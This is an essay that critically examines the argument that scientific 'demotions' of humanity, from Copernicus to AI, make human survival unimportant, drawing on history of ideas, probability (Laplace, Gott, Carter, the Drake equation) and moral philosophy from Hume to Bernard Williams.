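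The belief that other humanities could replace ours was still popular a century later. Camille Flammarion told his many readers that when our Sun died there would be other suns, other earths and "other humanities". In 1872 the French socialist Louis-Auguste Blanqui went further, arguing that an infinite universe must contain exact doubles of us, down to their clothes. As late as 1929, a Nobel-winning physicist wrote that the development of man might still be going on in a billion years on some Earth, "it matters not which".

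These writers could accept the loss of the humans on this planet because they expected humans to continue somewhere else, so they were not indifferent to human continuity in the sense that the decentering argument requires. A librarian may stay calm when a fire destroys one copy of *Don Quixote* because thousands of others exist, but her calm doesn't show that she would accept losing every copy in exchange for better novels. Some people during the Cold War came closer to accepting replacement. They hoped that if humans destroyed themselves, other rational beings, not necessarily human, would carry on trying to understand the universe.

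### How far the sources bear Moynihan out

Moynihan shows that many educated people believed in other humanities and that some of them found the belief consoling. The evidence is much weaker for his stronger claim that, because of this belief, "there was simply no pressure or need to care for the future".

Some of Moynihan's examples do not match their sources. He says that Pascal was frightened by countless inhabited globes that "know nothing of us". In the *Pensées*, Pascal says this of infinite spaces. The worlds full of animals come from a different passage, where he imagines whole universes inside the body of a mite. Moynihan also cites the Earl of Shaftesbury, who in 1711 compared the destruction of a planetary system to teething pain, a local evil that serves the good of the whole. But Shaftesbury mentions planets only as one example in a conditional sentence about what would count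 as a real evil, and he does not mention people living on them there.

An article in The Conversation attributes to Galileo, in the 1660s, the claim that an unpopulated world is impossible. Galileo died in 1642, and in his 1613 letters on sunspots he called it "false and damnable" to put inhabitants like us on the Moon and planets. The same article dates a remark by the astronomer Edmond Halley to 1753, eleven years after his death. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* places Halley's remarks in the 1690s, which is possible. Wright, Flammarion and Blanqui show that the belief existed, but these mistakes make it harder to judge how common it was.

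Some people believed in other inhabited worlds and still cared about human extinction. Kant said he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see has inhabitants. In 1795 he warned that a war of extermination would bring peace only "in the vast graveyard of the human race", and wanted such wars forbidden. According to The Conversation, he later worried that a more intelligent offshoot of humanity might push us aside.

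Other people gave up the belief without becoming more concerned about extinction. Some writers found the human story precious if we were alone in the universe, but others found it ridiculous. Baron d'Holbach, a French atheist, ridiculed the idea that people like us live on other planets, and complained that it stopped people from seeing that the human species could disappear. This is good evidence for Moynihan, because d'Holbach made the connection himself. But he raised the possibility mainly to deflate human pride, and he didn't call on anyone to prevent it. The Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi imagined an Earth that does not notice that humans have gone. In 1873 Nietzsche told a fable about clever animals on a remote star who invented knowledge and soon died out.

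The dates are also a problem. In The Conversation, the assurance starts to fail in the mid-eighteenth century, but in Moynihan's 2026 book it lasts into the early twentieth. Concern about extinction had grown a good deal by then. In 1826, Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel in which a plague destroys humanity. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that if everyone refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. Blanqui had published his book about our doubles only two years earlier.

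Moynihan could reply that ideas change unevenly, and he admits in a footnote that he is connecting thinkers who did not see themselves as part of one tradition. Salon (2023) offers a rival chronology of four abrupt shifts, the first in the mid-nineteenth century and the other three in the past 80 years. It adds that some ancient writers believed humans could or would die out, whereas Moynihan has written that the idea was not thinkable before the eighteenth century.

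People once worried less about extinction for simpler reasons. Many Christians expected God to end the world soon and save the faithful, and nobody could do anything about a comet. Freud wrote in 1931 that people could now easily exterminate one another "to the last man", and he linked much of their anxiety to this knowledge. Nuclear weapons later gave humans a way to destroy themselves that they could also choose not to use.

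Losing the old assurance did matter to some people. In 1953 the American anthropologist Loren Eiseley recalled that people had once believed in an infinity of time "in which man might arise again and again". Since the universe now seemed to have had a beginning, he wrote, the same hands would never build the cities of this world twice. His account supports a modest version of Moynihan's history, in which belief in other humanities comforted some people and its decline made extinction seem worse to some later people.

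### One premise, opposite morals

Carl Sagan believed in the Great Demotions as firmly as anyone, but he did not conclude that human survival was unimportant. In *Pale Blue Dot* he says the photograph of the tiny Earth underlines our responsibility to treat one another more kindly and "to preserve and cherish" the only home we have known. His argument depends less on the Earth's size than on its isolation. He saw nowhere else we could move to soon, and "no hint that help will come from elsewhere". The Earth's smallness is, if anything, another reason to take care of it.

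Sagan is also an awkward case for Moynihan, because Sagan thought the galaxy probably contained many other civilisations, yet did not think human extinction would be a small loss. In a 1983 essay on nuclear war, he estimated that extinction would prevent about 500 trillion future lives. By that measure, he wrote, it would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

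Moynihan tells a version of the dethronement story. He writes that the telescope "dethroned our sense of space" and that geology did the same for our sense of time. He adds a further step, in which scientists discover how many other histories were possible and how easily humans might never have existed. He concludes that we should take more care, because nothing like us will come again. In an earlier essay on the extinction of man, H. G. Wells wrote that it was part of humanity's "excessive egotism" that people found the idea of their extinction incredible. On this view, it is vain to assume that humans will survive, but there is nothing wrong with wanting them to.

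Cambria and colleagues, who call AI the fourth decentering, are more concerned with dignity than survival. They argue that Freud had already taken supremacy away from the self and left a more demanding ideal of interpreting oneself, responding ethically to others and having the courage to live "without flattering illusions". They write that people can emphasise "ethical responsibility and collective flourishing" instead of measuring their worth by whether they can outperform AI.

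This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a person loses dignity when a machine beats her at chess. But the paper doesn't apply it consistently. It also advises people to cultivate capacities that are "uniquely human for the time being", and one of its thought experiments imagines AI that outperforms humans at everything, including ethical deliberation. If dignity required being the best at ethics, humans would lose it once such AI existed. The answer works only if having these capacities is enough, however well anyone else uses them, and the same is true of the dignity Comte found in discovery. Even then, it explains why living humans deserve respect, but not why there should be humans in a thousand years.

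In Resilience's *Is a new Copernican Revolution already underway?* (2026), the American author Jeremy Lent accepts the usual story that Copernicus took away humanity's "cosmic pedestal", but argues that the same science put humans at the centre of the living world, as masters of a nature that existed for their use. He wants a second revolution to end this "human supremacy", and he sees early signs of such a revolution in the law. Ecuador gave nature constitutional rights in 2008, and in 2015 the protection of mangroves there forced out shrimp farmers. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with two guardians to act for it.

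Lent rejects the idea that humans hold a high rank more thoroughly than almost anyone else in this debate, but he still wants them to continue. He praises Wales for appointing a commissioner for future generations, and a Dutch court for requiring stronger climate action partly for the sake of those generations. He writes that the second revolution is "not to diminish us" but to restore us to our proper place within the living world.

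Some people who begin with the same worry about nature reach a much harsher conclusion. In *The Inhuman Condition*, Palmblad (2026) recalls a doctor in Brazil who told him that the way to end pollution and climate change was to "remove all humans". The doctor's reason was the damage humans do, not their lack of cosmic importance. Palmblad rejects this conclusion, but he also thinks it unrealistic to ask people to "decenter themselves". He agrees that the universe has no centre, but argues that every organism is at the centre of its own surroundings and that humans can only start from theirs. He thinks people who really cared about all humans, present and future, would have to care for the planet that keeps them alive. Palmblad and Lent both want to protect people and nature, but Lent asks humans to give up the central position that Palmblad asks them to keep.

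### What people say when researchers ask them

People who publish their thoughts on the cosmos are an unusual group, but psychologists have asked more ordinary people related questions. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, ran five studies with 2,507 participants from the British and American public and British students. In the first, about 78 per cent of 183 Americans said that human extinction should be prevented.

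The main experiment used a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. In a similar case, Parfit had argued that the second difference was greater, because extinction also prevents all the generations that would have followed. Only about 23 per cent of participants agreed with him.

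The answers changed a good deal with the details. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to just under half when either the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them or the victims were zebras. It rose to about three-quarters when the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people ordinarily focus on the immediate victims and overlook what might have come later.

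The roughly 77 per cent who saw the greater difference elsewhere were not indifferent to extinction. They could think it terrible and still see a bigger difference in the deaths of several billion people. The infertility version comes closest to peaceful replacement, but it includes no AI successors. We therefore can't tell whether the participants who wanted to save a wonderful future wanted humans to live in it or would have been satisfied with anyone living in it.

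Research on awe deals more directly with feeling small. Paul Piff, Pia Dietze and colleagues (2015), in *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior*, ran five studies with 2,078 participants. In a representative sample of 1,519 Americans, those who said they often felt awe gave away more of the raffle tickets they were given. In another study, 90 students spent a minute looking up at either a grove of tall eucalyptus trees or a building. An experimenter then dropped some pens, pretending it was an accident, and the students who had looked at the trees picked up more pens. In several of the studies, a sense of being small beside something larger helped explain the generosity.

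Yang Bai and colleagues (2017), in *Awe, the Diminished Self, and Collective Engagement*, found the same sense of smallness in a study of more than 1,100 travellers from 42 countries. Visitors at a viewpoint in Yosemite National Park drew themselves smaller than visitors at Fisherman's Wharf, a busy tourist district in San Francisco. This supports the link between awe and feeling small, although the travellers had chosen where to go. The study did not repeat the test with the pens.

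The students under the trees were not less helpful, which is evidence against the idea that feeling small makes people care less about others. But picking up a stranger's pens is very different from caring whether humanity survives, and a person can feel small beside a tree without believing that humans in general are unimportant.

None of these experiments taught people about past decenterings and then asked them about AI successors. A direct test would have one group read the dethronement story and another read the historians' version, in which Copernicus raised the Earth into the heavens. It would then ask both groups about a future in which the last humans die peacefully and AI carries on. Both groups would have learned that the Earth is a planet, so the astronomy alone could not explain a difference in their answers.

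## Whether past demotions predict the next one

According to step 2 of the decentering argument, research has repeatedly corrected people's beliefs that humans are special, so whatever people now believe about human specialness will probably turn out to be wrong too.

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar induction. In 1981 Larry Laudan published a list of theories that had once worked well but that scientists later abandoned. It included the theories of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and the ether, which supposedly carried light waves. Laudan wanted to refute the view that a theory's success is good evidence of its truth. Many readers drew the broader conclusion that most successful theories of the past were false, so most of today's probably are too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

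Some critics of Laudan's list, including Stathis Psillos, would count only mature theories that had correctly predicted something new, which rules out many of his examples. John Worrall pointed out in 1989 that scientists often keep the best part of a theory they abandon. Augustin Fresnel believed in the ether when he worked out how much light a glass surface reflects, and physicists still use his equations. Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that Laudan had ignored base rates. If hardly anyone has a disease, most of the positive results from even a good medical test are false. Likewise, if nearly all early theories were false, many of the successful ones would be false too, even if success is a reliable sign of truth.

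These replies also apply to the dethronement story. It includes a belief that few people held, that the centre of the universe was a place of honour. It also leaves out what survived each discovery. Darwin changed the account of where humans came from, but humans were still the only animals known to study the question. The list of demotions gives a skewed base rate because it omits true beliefs about human distinctiveness. Humans are the only animals that write books or build telescopes, but the list doesn't count each century without a counterexample as a failed demotion.

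The two inductions are also hard to use together. If the record of abandoned theories were a good reason to distrust current science, it would also be a reason to distrust evolution and the measured distances to other galaxies, the findings that supposedly demoted us.

### Four demotions and Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession shows how much depends on the choice of cases. Suppose that an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and that beforehand every value of its underlying chance *p*, from 0 to 1, seemed equally likely. The probability that it happens next time is the average of *p*, weighted by how well each value fits the record:

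∫*p*ˢ⁺¹(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ d*p* ÷ ∫*p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ d*p* = (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

With no trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/2 that the next trial succeeds, and each success raises that probability. If we accept the usual list of demotions before AI, there have been four successes in four trials, so the rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next case is also a demotion.

But two of the four demotions are doubtful. Few people lost an honour when Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, and the discovery of unconscious thought didn't take away humans' place, purpose or rank. Without these two, the record is two out of two and the estimate falls to 3/4.

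The list also has no contrary cases, findings that humans are more unusual than informed people had supposed. One candidate is that astronomers have found no people on the other planets, though many educated Europeans once expected them to. Another is the failure of the steady state theory. In 1948 Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed that the universe looks much the same at all times as well as in all places, which would make our era ordinary. Astronomers gave up the theory when they found that the universe used to be very different. Adding these two cases gives two demotions in four trials, and a probability of 1/2.

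| Cases counted | Demotions | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus, Darwin, the galaxies, the unconscious | 4 of 4 | 5/6 |
| Darwin, the galaxies | 2 of 2 | 3/4 |
| Darwin, the galaxies, the empty planets, the steady state theory | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |

These fractions are not real estimates. They show only that the answer is sensitive to which cases are counted, and that easily defended choices can move it from 5/6 to 1/2. A defender of the dethronement story might rightly object that finding Mars empty did not restore any honour to humans, but discovering how far away Andromeda is did not take any from them either.

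Sagan's list of "Great Demotions" includes only cases in which humans lost a special status. Predicting the next demotion from that list could overstate its likelihood, just as judging a drug only by letters from patients who recovered could overstate how well it works.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and they aren't. Once astronomers accepted that the Earth was a planet, it was easier to see the Sun as a star, and then to wonder whether the Milky Way was one system among many. These are stages of one discovery about location at least as much as they are separate discoveries. Counting Shapley's work and Hubble's as two demotions instead of one would raise the record to five out of five without adding any evidence.

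The cases are also about different things, and losing a central place is no evidence about rank in ability, just as four flat tyres are no evidence that the engine is about to fail. Laplace applied his rule to whether the Sun will rise tomorrow, and added that someone who understood why it rises would be far more confident than the rule allows. In the same way, anyone who wants to know whether machines will surpass humans at some task should study the machines and the task, since the Copernican precedent is of very little help.

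### The Copernican principle as a sampling rule

The Copernican principle seems to avoid these problems because it doesn't depend on a list of past cases. *The Ethics of Astrobiology and the Cosmic Bet Argument* (Lo Sapio, 2024) quotes the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's simple reason for it. Of all the places where intelligent observers could be, there are "only a few special and many non-special places", so any given observer is probably in a non-special one. This is a sampling rule, under which people should reason as if their position had been picked at random.

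Gott applied the rule to time. According to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), a critical paper by the physicist Carlton Caves, the idea came to him at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. If nothing was special about the timing of his visit, it had a 50 per cent chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. Gott therefore gave the Wall even odds of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

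For scientific purposes he preferred 95 per cent. Let *t* be how long something has lasted and *T* its total duration, and suppose that the fraction *t*/*T* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then there is a 95 per cent chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40. If the fraction is 1/40, one part of the duration is over and 39 parts remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. If it is 39/40, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. So, with 95 per cent confidence:

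*t*/39 < future duration < 39*t*

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott (1993) takes *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old and concludes that humans will last at least another 5,100 years but no more than another 7.8 million, for a total lifespan of 0.2 million to 8 million years. He says that this result requires only the assumption that you are a random intelligent observer.

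The main objection is that people who use the formula know the age of the thing and usually know something about how long such things last. Caves (2008), in a follow-up also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, imagines a baseball fan who tells a 60-year-old that he has a 50 per cent chance of living to 120. Once the fan knows the man's age, he should rely on what he knows about human lifespans, not on the fact that roughly half the people in a large crowd are in the first half of their lives.

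Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of six elderly dogs, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its current age. Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets." All six dogs died before reaching twice that age, so Caves would have won every bet.

Caves shows that the formula gives the right prediction if, before learning the age, one thinks the probability of a total duration *T* falls off as 1/*T*². This amounts to having no idea whether the thing lasts for minutes or for millennia. Gott defends the formula by reporting that it had succeeded for 94.55 per cent of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, with one case still undecided. That is a good result, but Caves expects the formula to pass this sort of test, because Gott took all the leaders together, however long they had been in office. The result doesn't show that the formula works for a particular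 leader who has just been sworn in for a four-year term.

Humanity is more like the 60-year-old than like the crowd. Palaeontologists know roughly how long other mammal species have lasted, and people who study nuclear war or asteroids have some idea of the dangers. Humans also had no means of destroying themselves for nearly all of their 200,000 years, so surviving that long is weak evidence of how they will manage now that they have one.

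Even if the formula were reliable, it would forecast only how long humans will last, and people could accept that forecast whether or not they cared about human survival. Gott believed the dethronement story and generalised it further than almost anyone, but he still cared. In a New Scientist article, he begins with Copernicus, who "displaced humanity from its privileged place" at the centre of the universe, then introduces the sampling rule and argues that we should improve our chances of survival by colonising space soon.

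### Carter's objection at the Copernicus anniversary

In September 1973 astronomers met in Cracow to celebrate the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. The physicist Brandon Carter spoke there about an idea he had been working on since the 1960s (Ellis, 2011, *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*). In his talk, *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, Carter protested against "exaggerated subservience to the 'Copernican principle'". He said Copernicus had taught a sound lesson, that we should not assume without good reason that we are at the centre, but astronomers had stretched it into the dogma that our situation cannot be privileged in any way.

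Carter proposed the anthropic principle, the idea that observers can see the universe only from places and times that allow them to exist, so their surroundings are not a fair sample of it. Most of the universe is nearly empty space where nobody could live, so any observer is somewhere quite unusual.

His main example was a dispute between two physicists. In 1937 Paul Dirac noticed that a huge number based on the age of the universe was close to another based on the strength of gravity. The universe keeps aging, so if gravity stays the same the match is temporary, and it would be a strange coincidence for us to be alive while it lasts. Dirac suggested that gravity weakens as the universe ages, which would keep the two numbers in step. In 1961 Robert Dicke offered a more ordinary explanation. Living things need a star that is still burning and elements that earlier stars made before they burned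 out. Observers therefore appear when the universe is about as old as a typical star gets, and since the strength of gravity determines how old that is, they will find that the two numbers match.

Dirac treated the present as a random moment. In a 1994 letter quoted in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, Carter described this approach as the assumption that our location in space and time is "entirely random a priori". Dicke treated the present as a random moment among those in which observers could exist, and later measurements of gravity supported him.

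Carter's later lecture, *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, distinguishes three sampling rules. They differ in what a traveller could infer if she were set down blindfolded in an unknown country and then saw a single village. Under what Carter calls the autocentric principle, she could infer nothing about anywhere else. Under the ubiquity principle, the strong form of the Copernican principle, she should expect the whole country to look like the village, including the lakes and mountain tops. Under the anthropic principle, she should take the village as typical of places where travellers can be set down.

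The privilege Carter had in mind is only that our surroundings have to be fit for observers, which implies nothing about central purpose or high rank. He regretted the word "anthropic", because the principle applies equally to any extraterrestrials who do astronomy. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, also credits Copernicus with "de-throning the Earth" and says that the effort to escape human-centred prejudice was entirely justified until people took it too far.

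The same paper explains why our own existence is poor evidence that life is common. Suppose a farmer is losing wheat from his barn and wants to know whether mice or rats are to blame. He sets a mousetrap and catches a mouse. This is not evidence against rats, because the trap could not have caught one. Similarly, the first planet anyone examines for life is bound to be the one they live on, so they will find life there whether life is common or extremely rare.

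A single observation can mislead even when the sampling is fair. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a cell. She knows that Wales and the United States exist but not how many people live in either. If every possible division of the population between them seems equally likely to her, learning that she was born in Wales should raise her probability that Wales is the more populous country from 1/2 to 3/4. Her reasoning is correct, but Wales has far fewer people. Most people who reasoned as she does would be right, because most of them are American, but Alice can't tell from her cell that she is one of the exceptions.

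### Whether humans are alone

If the Copernican principle guaranteed that humans are typical in every respect, other intelligent beings should be common. Nobody has found any, and several lines of research suggest that there may be few or none.

One of them is Carter's own. He noted that humans appeared about five billion years into the Sun's life of about ten billion. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about five billion years, the similarity to the lifetime of a star would be a coincidence, since evolution and the burning of stars have little to do with each other. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On nearly every planet, the star would then die before observers appeared. On the few where they did appear, they would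 tend to appear late, because if evolution has to pass through *n* very improbable steps, the chance of having completed them all by time *t* grows roughly as *t*ⁿ.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation of our late arrival. The early Earth could not have supported humans, and perhaps not animals or complex cells either, so humans could evolve only after the planet changed. A step that seems to have happened only once may not have been improbable, since other lineages could have taken it and died out. On this account, human-like life could be likely on planets that develop as ours did. Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted Carter, only produced a testable alternative.

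Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee published the Rare Earth hypothesis in 2000. As Mills and colleagues summarise it, planets like ours are so rare, and animal-like life so unlikely to develop, that Earth may be the only planet in the Milky Way with such life.

People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets on which life begins, and by how long a civilisation stays detectable. They typically enter a best guess for each factor, and *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading this can be. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should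 have about 100 civilisations. The probability that it has none is then less than one in 10⁴³. But if the calculation uses the whole range for each factor instead of its midpoint, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because it is not unusual for several factors to be small at once.

Real uncertainty is much greater than in this example, especially about how easily life begins. When Sandberg and colleagues used ranges they thought reflected current knowledge, they found a 52 per cent probability that we are alone in the galaxy and 38 per cent that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for our failure to detect anyone else raises these figures to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe, depending on what we assume we would have noticed. They stress that this is "a statement about our state of knowledge, rather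 than a new measurement".

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that the calculation leaves out the one civilisation we know about. Many of the model's more pessimistic settings make it very unlikely that the observable universe would contain even one. If each of *N* planets has a chance *p* of producing a civilisation, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Baak and Snoek discard the settings for which this probability is below about 5 per cent. In their version of the model, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe then drops from 26 to 2.4 per cent, but the probability that we are alone in the galaxy drops only from 48 to 32 per cent.

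They admit that their premise is controversial, since Carter held that our existence is no evidence. They defend it with the example of a coin that has come up heads many times in a row. The run of heads has already happened, but it is still evidence that the coin is unfair, because one should ask how likely the run was before anyone tossed the coin.

Brewer and colleagues reach the same formula by another route, but present it as support for the view that our existence tells us very little. The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Both rule out the most extreme pessimism, but our existence alone doesn't show, in either paper, whether there are two civilisations or two billion. The fall to 2.4 per cent depends on counting only the planets in the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us. The universe probably continues well beyond it. If *N* includes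 the planets there too, civilisations could be so rare that we should expect none in a region the size of the observable universe, and it would still be no surprise that one exists somewhere.

Brewer and colleagues also examine the common argument that life must begin easily because it began early on Earth, perhaps within half a billion years. They find that this early start slightly favours the view that life begins easily, but that it could still quite possibly begin very rarely.

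So nobody knows whether humans are typical in this respect, and the Copernican principle can't settle it. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, defends only a "Weak Copernican Principle", the view that the processes that produced us have some chance, however small, of happening independently elsewhere. This is much easier to believe than the claim that they happen often, and it could be true even if we are the only intelligent life within billions of light-years.

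Suppose the induction in step 2 were sound, and astronomers picked up a signal from another civilisation next year. They would learn that humans are not the only intelligent beings. If they instead searched the whole sky and found nobody, they would have good evidence that humans are very rare. Lo Sapio already argues from the evidence for rarity that human extinction would matter to the cosmos, which reverses the decentering argument. Both arguments start from a scientific fact about how unusual humans are, but their conclusions about what to care about need support from outside the science. Similarly, learning that there are about 7,000 languages in the world doesn't tell a Breton speaker whether to teach hers to her children.

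## Whether a place in the universe can settle what humans are worth

In 1740, in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained about how writers on morality argue. They reason for a while about what is and is not the case, proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". Hume thought this change was easy to miss and very important. "Ought" expresses a new relation, he wrote, so a writer who introduces it should explain how it follows from statements that contain no "ought".

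Facts still matter to what people should do. Some mushrooms are poisonous, and that is a good reason not to serve them, but only because people ought not to poison their guests, a premise too obvious to need stating. Philosophers have looked for exceptions to Hume's rule. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay. If Searle is right, it is because promising is a practice whose rules already create obligations. Orbiting an ordinary star is not such a practice, so his exception would not apply to it.

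According to the first version of step 3, humans matter less than they thought because they are off-centre, tiny, short-lived or ordinary. This inference from place to worth needs a further premise, for example that being off-centre makes something matter less. Each fact needs its own premise of this kind, and people seldom state it.

### Four candidates for the missing premise

The premise that location determines worth is the hardest to believe once someone states it. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, compares it to treating the universe as a theatre in which we have discovered that we have "lousy seats". He notes that believers considered God important without ever thinking that God lived at the centre of the universe. In modern astronomy, humans are at the centre of their observable universe, which is a sphere around the observer because light has had the same time to arrive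 from every direction. An astronomer in Andromeda would be at the centre of hers for the same reason, and nobody thinks this position makes humans more important.

People who accepted Aristotle's division between the unchanging heavens and the decaying Earth had a reason to judge things by their location. Galileo and Newton got rid of that division, and since then no region of space has been better than any other. The argument that humans lost worth by losing their place at the centre therefore depends on a ranking of places that the new astronomy abolished. It also relies on location more than most medieval writers did, since they usually based human worth on the soul.

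Size impresses people more. Kahane quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who called humans "just a chemical scum on a moderate-sized planet". Against this, he quotes Bertrand Russell, who observed late in life that Isaac Newton "was very much smaller than a hippopotamus". If our worth depended on our size compared with the universe, it would shrink as the universe expands, and our pain would matter less over time. Whether we seem small also depends on what we are compared with. In Pascal's *Pensées*, the human body is lost in the universe but is "a colossus, a world" beside the smallest parts of a mite. Pascal adds that next to the infinite "all finites are equal". If the universe is infinite, a human being and a galaxy both take up zero percent of it.

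Even if location or size affected worth, neither would distinguish humans from their AI successors, who would start out on the same small planet. Schmidhuber expects the successors to spread through the galaxy, but humans who did the same would take up just as much room. If nothing on such a small planet matters, then neither the successors' happiness nor any cruelty committed on Earth matters. Few successionists would accept that, since most hope for something from the machines.

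Some people think humanity's short duration makes it unimportant. Kahane quotes the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, who argues that if there is no God, the human race will eventually die out, and so it "makes no ultimate difference whether it ever did exist". Kahane replies that extinction cannot undo whatever good people have enjoyed by then.

Duration has some connection with value, because more of a good thing is usually better. If human life produces value *v* each year, and humans could last *T* years but die out after *t*, the loss is *v*(*T* − *t*). This is a reason to want humans to last longer, which counts against indifference.

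The premise about uniqueness, that ordinary things matter less, is the most plausible of the four. Rarity makes some things worth more. Kahane's example is the remains of a shattered antique statue, which are more precious if few others like it exist. But being in an ordinary place is different from being common. The Sun is an ordinary star in an ordinary part of the galaxy, and astronomers can infer very little from this about how many other stars have people living near them. Given the estimates of rarity in the last section, humans may be alone.

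If humans are not alone in the universe, they lose only part of their value. Kahane distinguishes intrinsic value, which a thing has because of what it is like in itself, from extrinsic value, which depends partly on its surroundings. The value the statue gets from being rare is extrinsic. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so it is just as bad when a million other people have the same pain. Similarly, a mother doesn't usually value her first child less after having a second.

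### What thinkers have valued instead of size

Pascal found human dignity in thought. In the *Pensées*, in a passage beside the one about the thinking reed, he says that he must not look for his dignity in space, because "I should have no more if I possessed whole worlds". This remark works as a test of the premise about size. If being small took dignity away, acquiring planets ought to add some. He also says that the universe encompasses him in space, while he encompasses it in thought, using the French verb *comprendre*, which means both "contain" and "understand".

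At the end of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant writes that "the starry heavens above me and the moral law within me" fill the mind with admiration and awe. For him, the sight of countless worlds destroys his importance as an animal, which must soon return its matter to a planet that is itself only a speck. The moral law raises his worth without limit, because it shows him that he can act for reasons that do not come from his animal nature. Kant thus accepts that our bodies are insignificant but denies that our worth lies in them.

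Both men believed in God, but the point doesn't depend on religion. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, was an atheist, and he made the same point in a talk to a discussion society in February 1925. The talk is printed at the end of Ramsey (1931), *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays*. He was responding to a lecture in which Russell had dwelt on how small people are beside the stars. Ramsey said he took no credit for weighing nearly seventeen stone (about 108 kilograms). "The stars may be large, but they cannot think or love," he said, and these qualities impressed him far more than size did.

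Ramsey said he pictured the world in perspective, not to scale, with humans in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He saw time the same way. Everything will die when the world cools, he said, but that is so far off that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". At an annual discount rate of *r*, a loss *t* years from now counts as 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ of the same loss today. At 3 per cent, a loss in a thousand years counts as about one seven-trillionth.

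Discounting the future is a poor defence of human survival, since it also makes human extinction in a thousand years negligible. Ramsey himself called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in a 1928 paper on how much a country should save. His better remark about time is that the present is no less valuable "because the future will be blank".

Ramsey thought the size of the universe was neither good nor bad in itself, and he didn't think he had refuted anybody. It thrilled him and depressed other people, and he recommended his own reaction because it was pleasanter and helped him get things done. This gives him no answer to someone whose picture of the world has machines in the foreground, but that person can't cite astronomy against him either.

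In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel argues that if our lives are absurd, they would be no less absurd if we filled the universe, and that a life that is absurd at seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever. He also answers the complaint that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. If that is true, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now will not matter then.

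Nagel still thought the feeling had a real basis. People take their lives seriously, but they can also step back and see that whatever they are serious about is open to doubt. He thought this conflict made life absurd, and it would arise even for a giant who filled the universe, since the giant could step back too. Imagining oneself as a speck in the universe is a vivid way of stepping back, which may be why people mistake the universe's size for the cause.

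Pascal, Kant and Ramsey valued thought, morality and love, none of which belongs to one species by definition. Kant was sure that other planets had inhabitants, and he would have said that the moral law applied to them. If an AI could really think and love, it would have whatever worth these capacities give. The three thinkers' arguments defend human worth against the idea that our place in the universe diminishes it, but they don't show that anything would be missing if other beings with the same capacities replaced humans.

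### Whether there is a test to fail

The English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), rejects the question of how much humans matter to the universe. Most Renaissance thinkers, he writes, assumed that humans have "a definite measure of importance" in the scheme of things. Some considered them the most perfect beings in creation. Martin Luther thought them wretched and fallen, but he also thought their fall was absolutely important because God cared about it. Williams observes that people who now call humans cosmically insignificant still assume that the universe has a scale of importance, and they place humans very near the bottom of it.

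Williams thinks there is no such scale. In his view, people who feel insignificant confuse failing "some test of cosmic significance" with there being no test. Hume wrote that a man's life is "of no greater importance to the universe than that of an oyster". This could mean that both lives rank very low, or that there is no scale on which to rank them.

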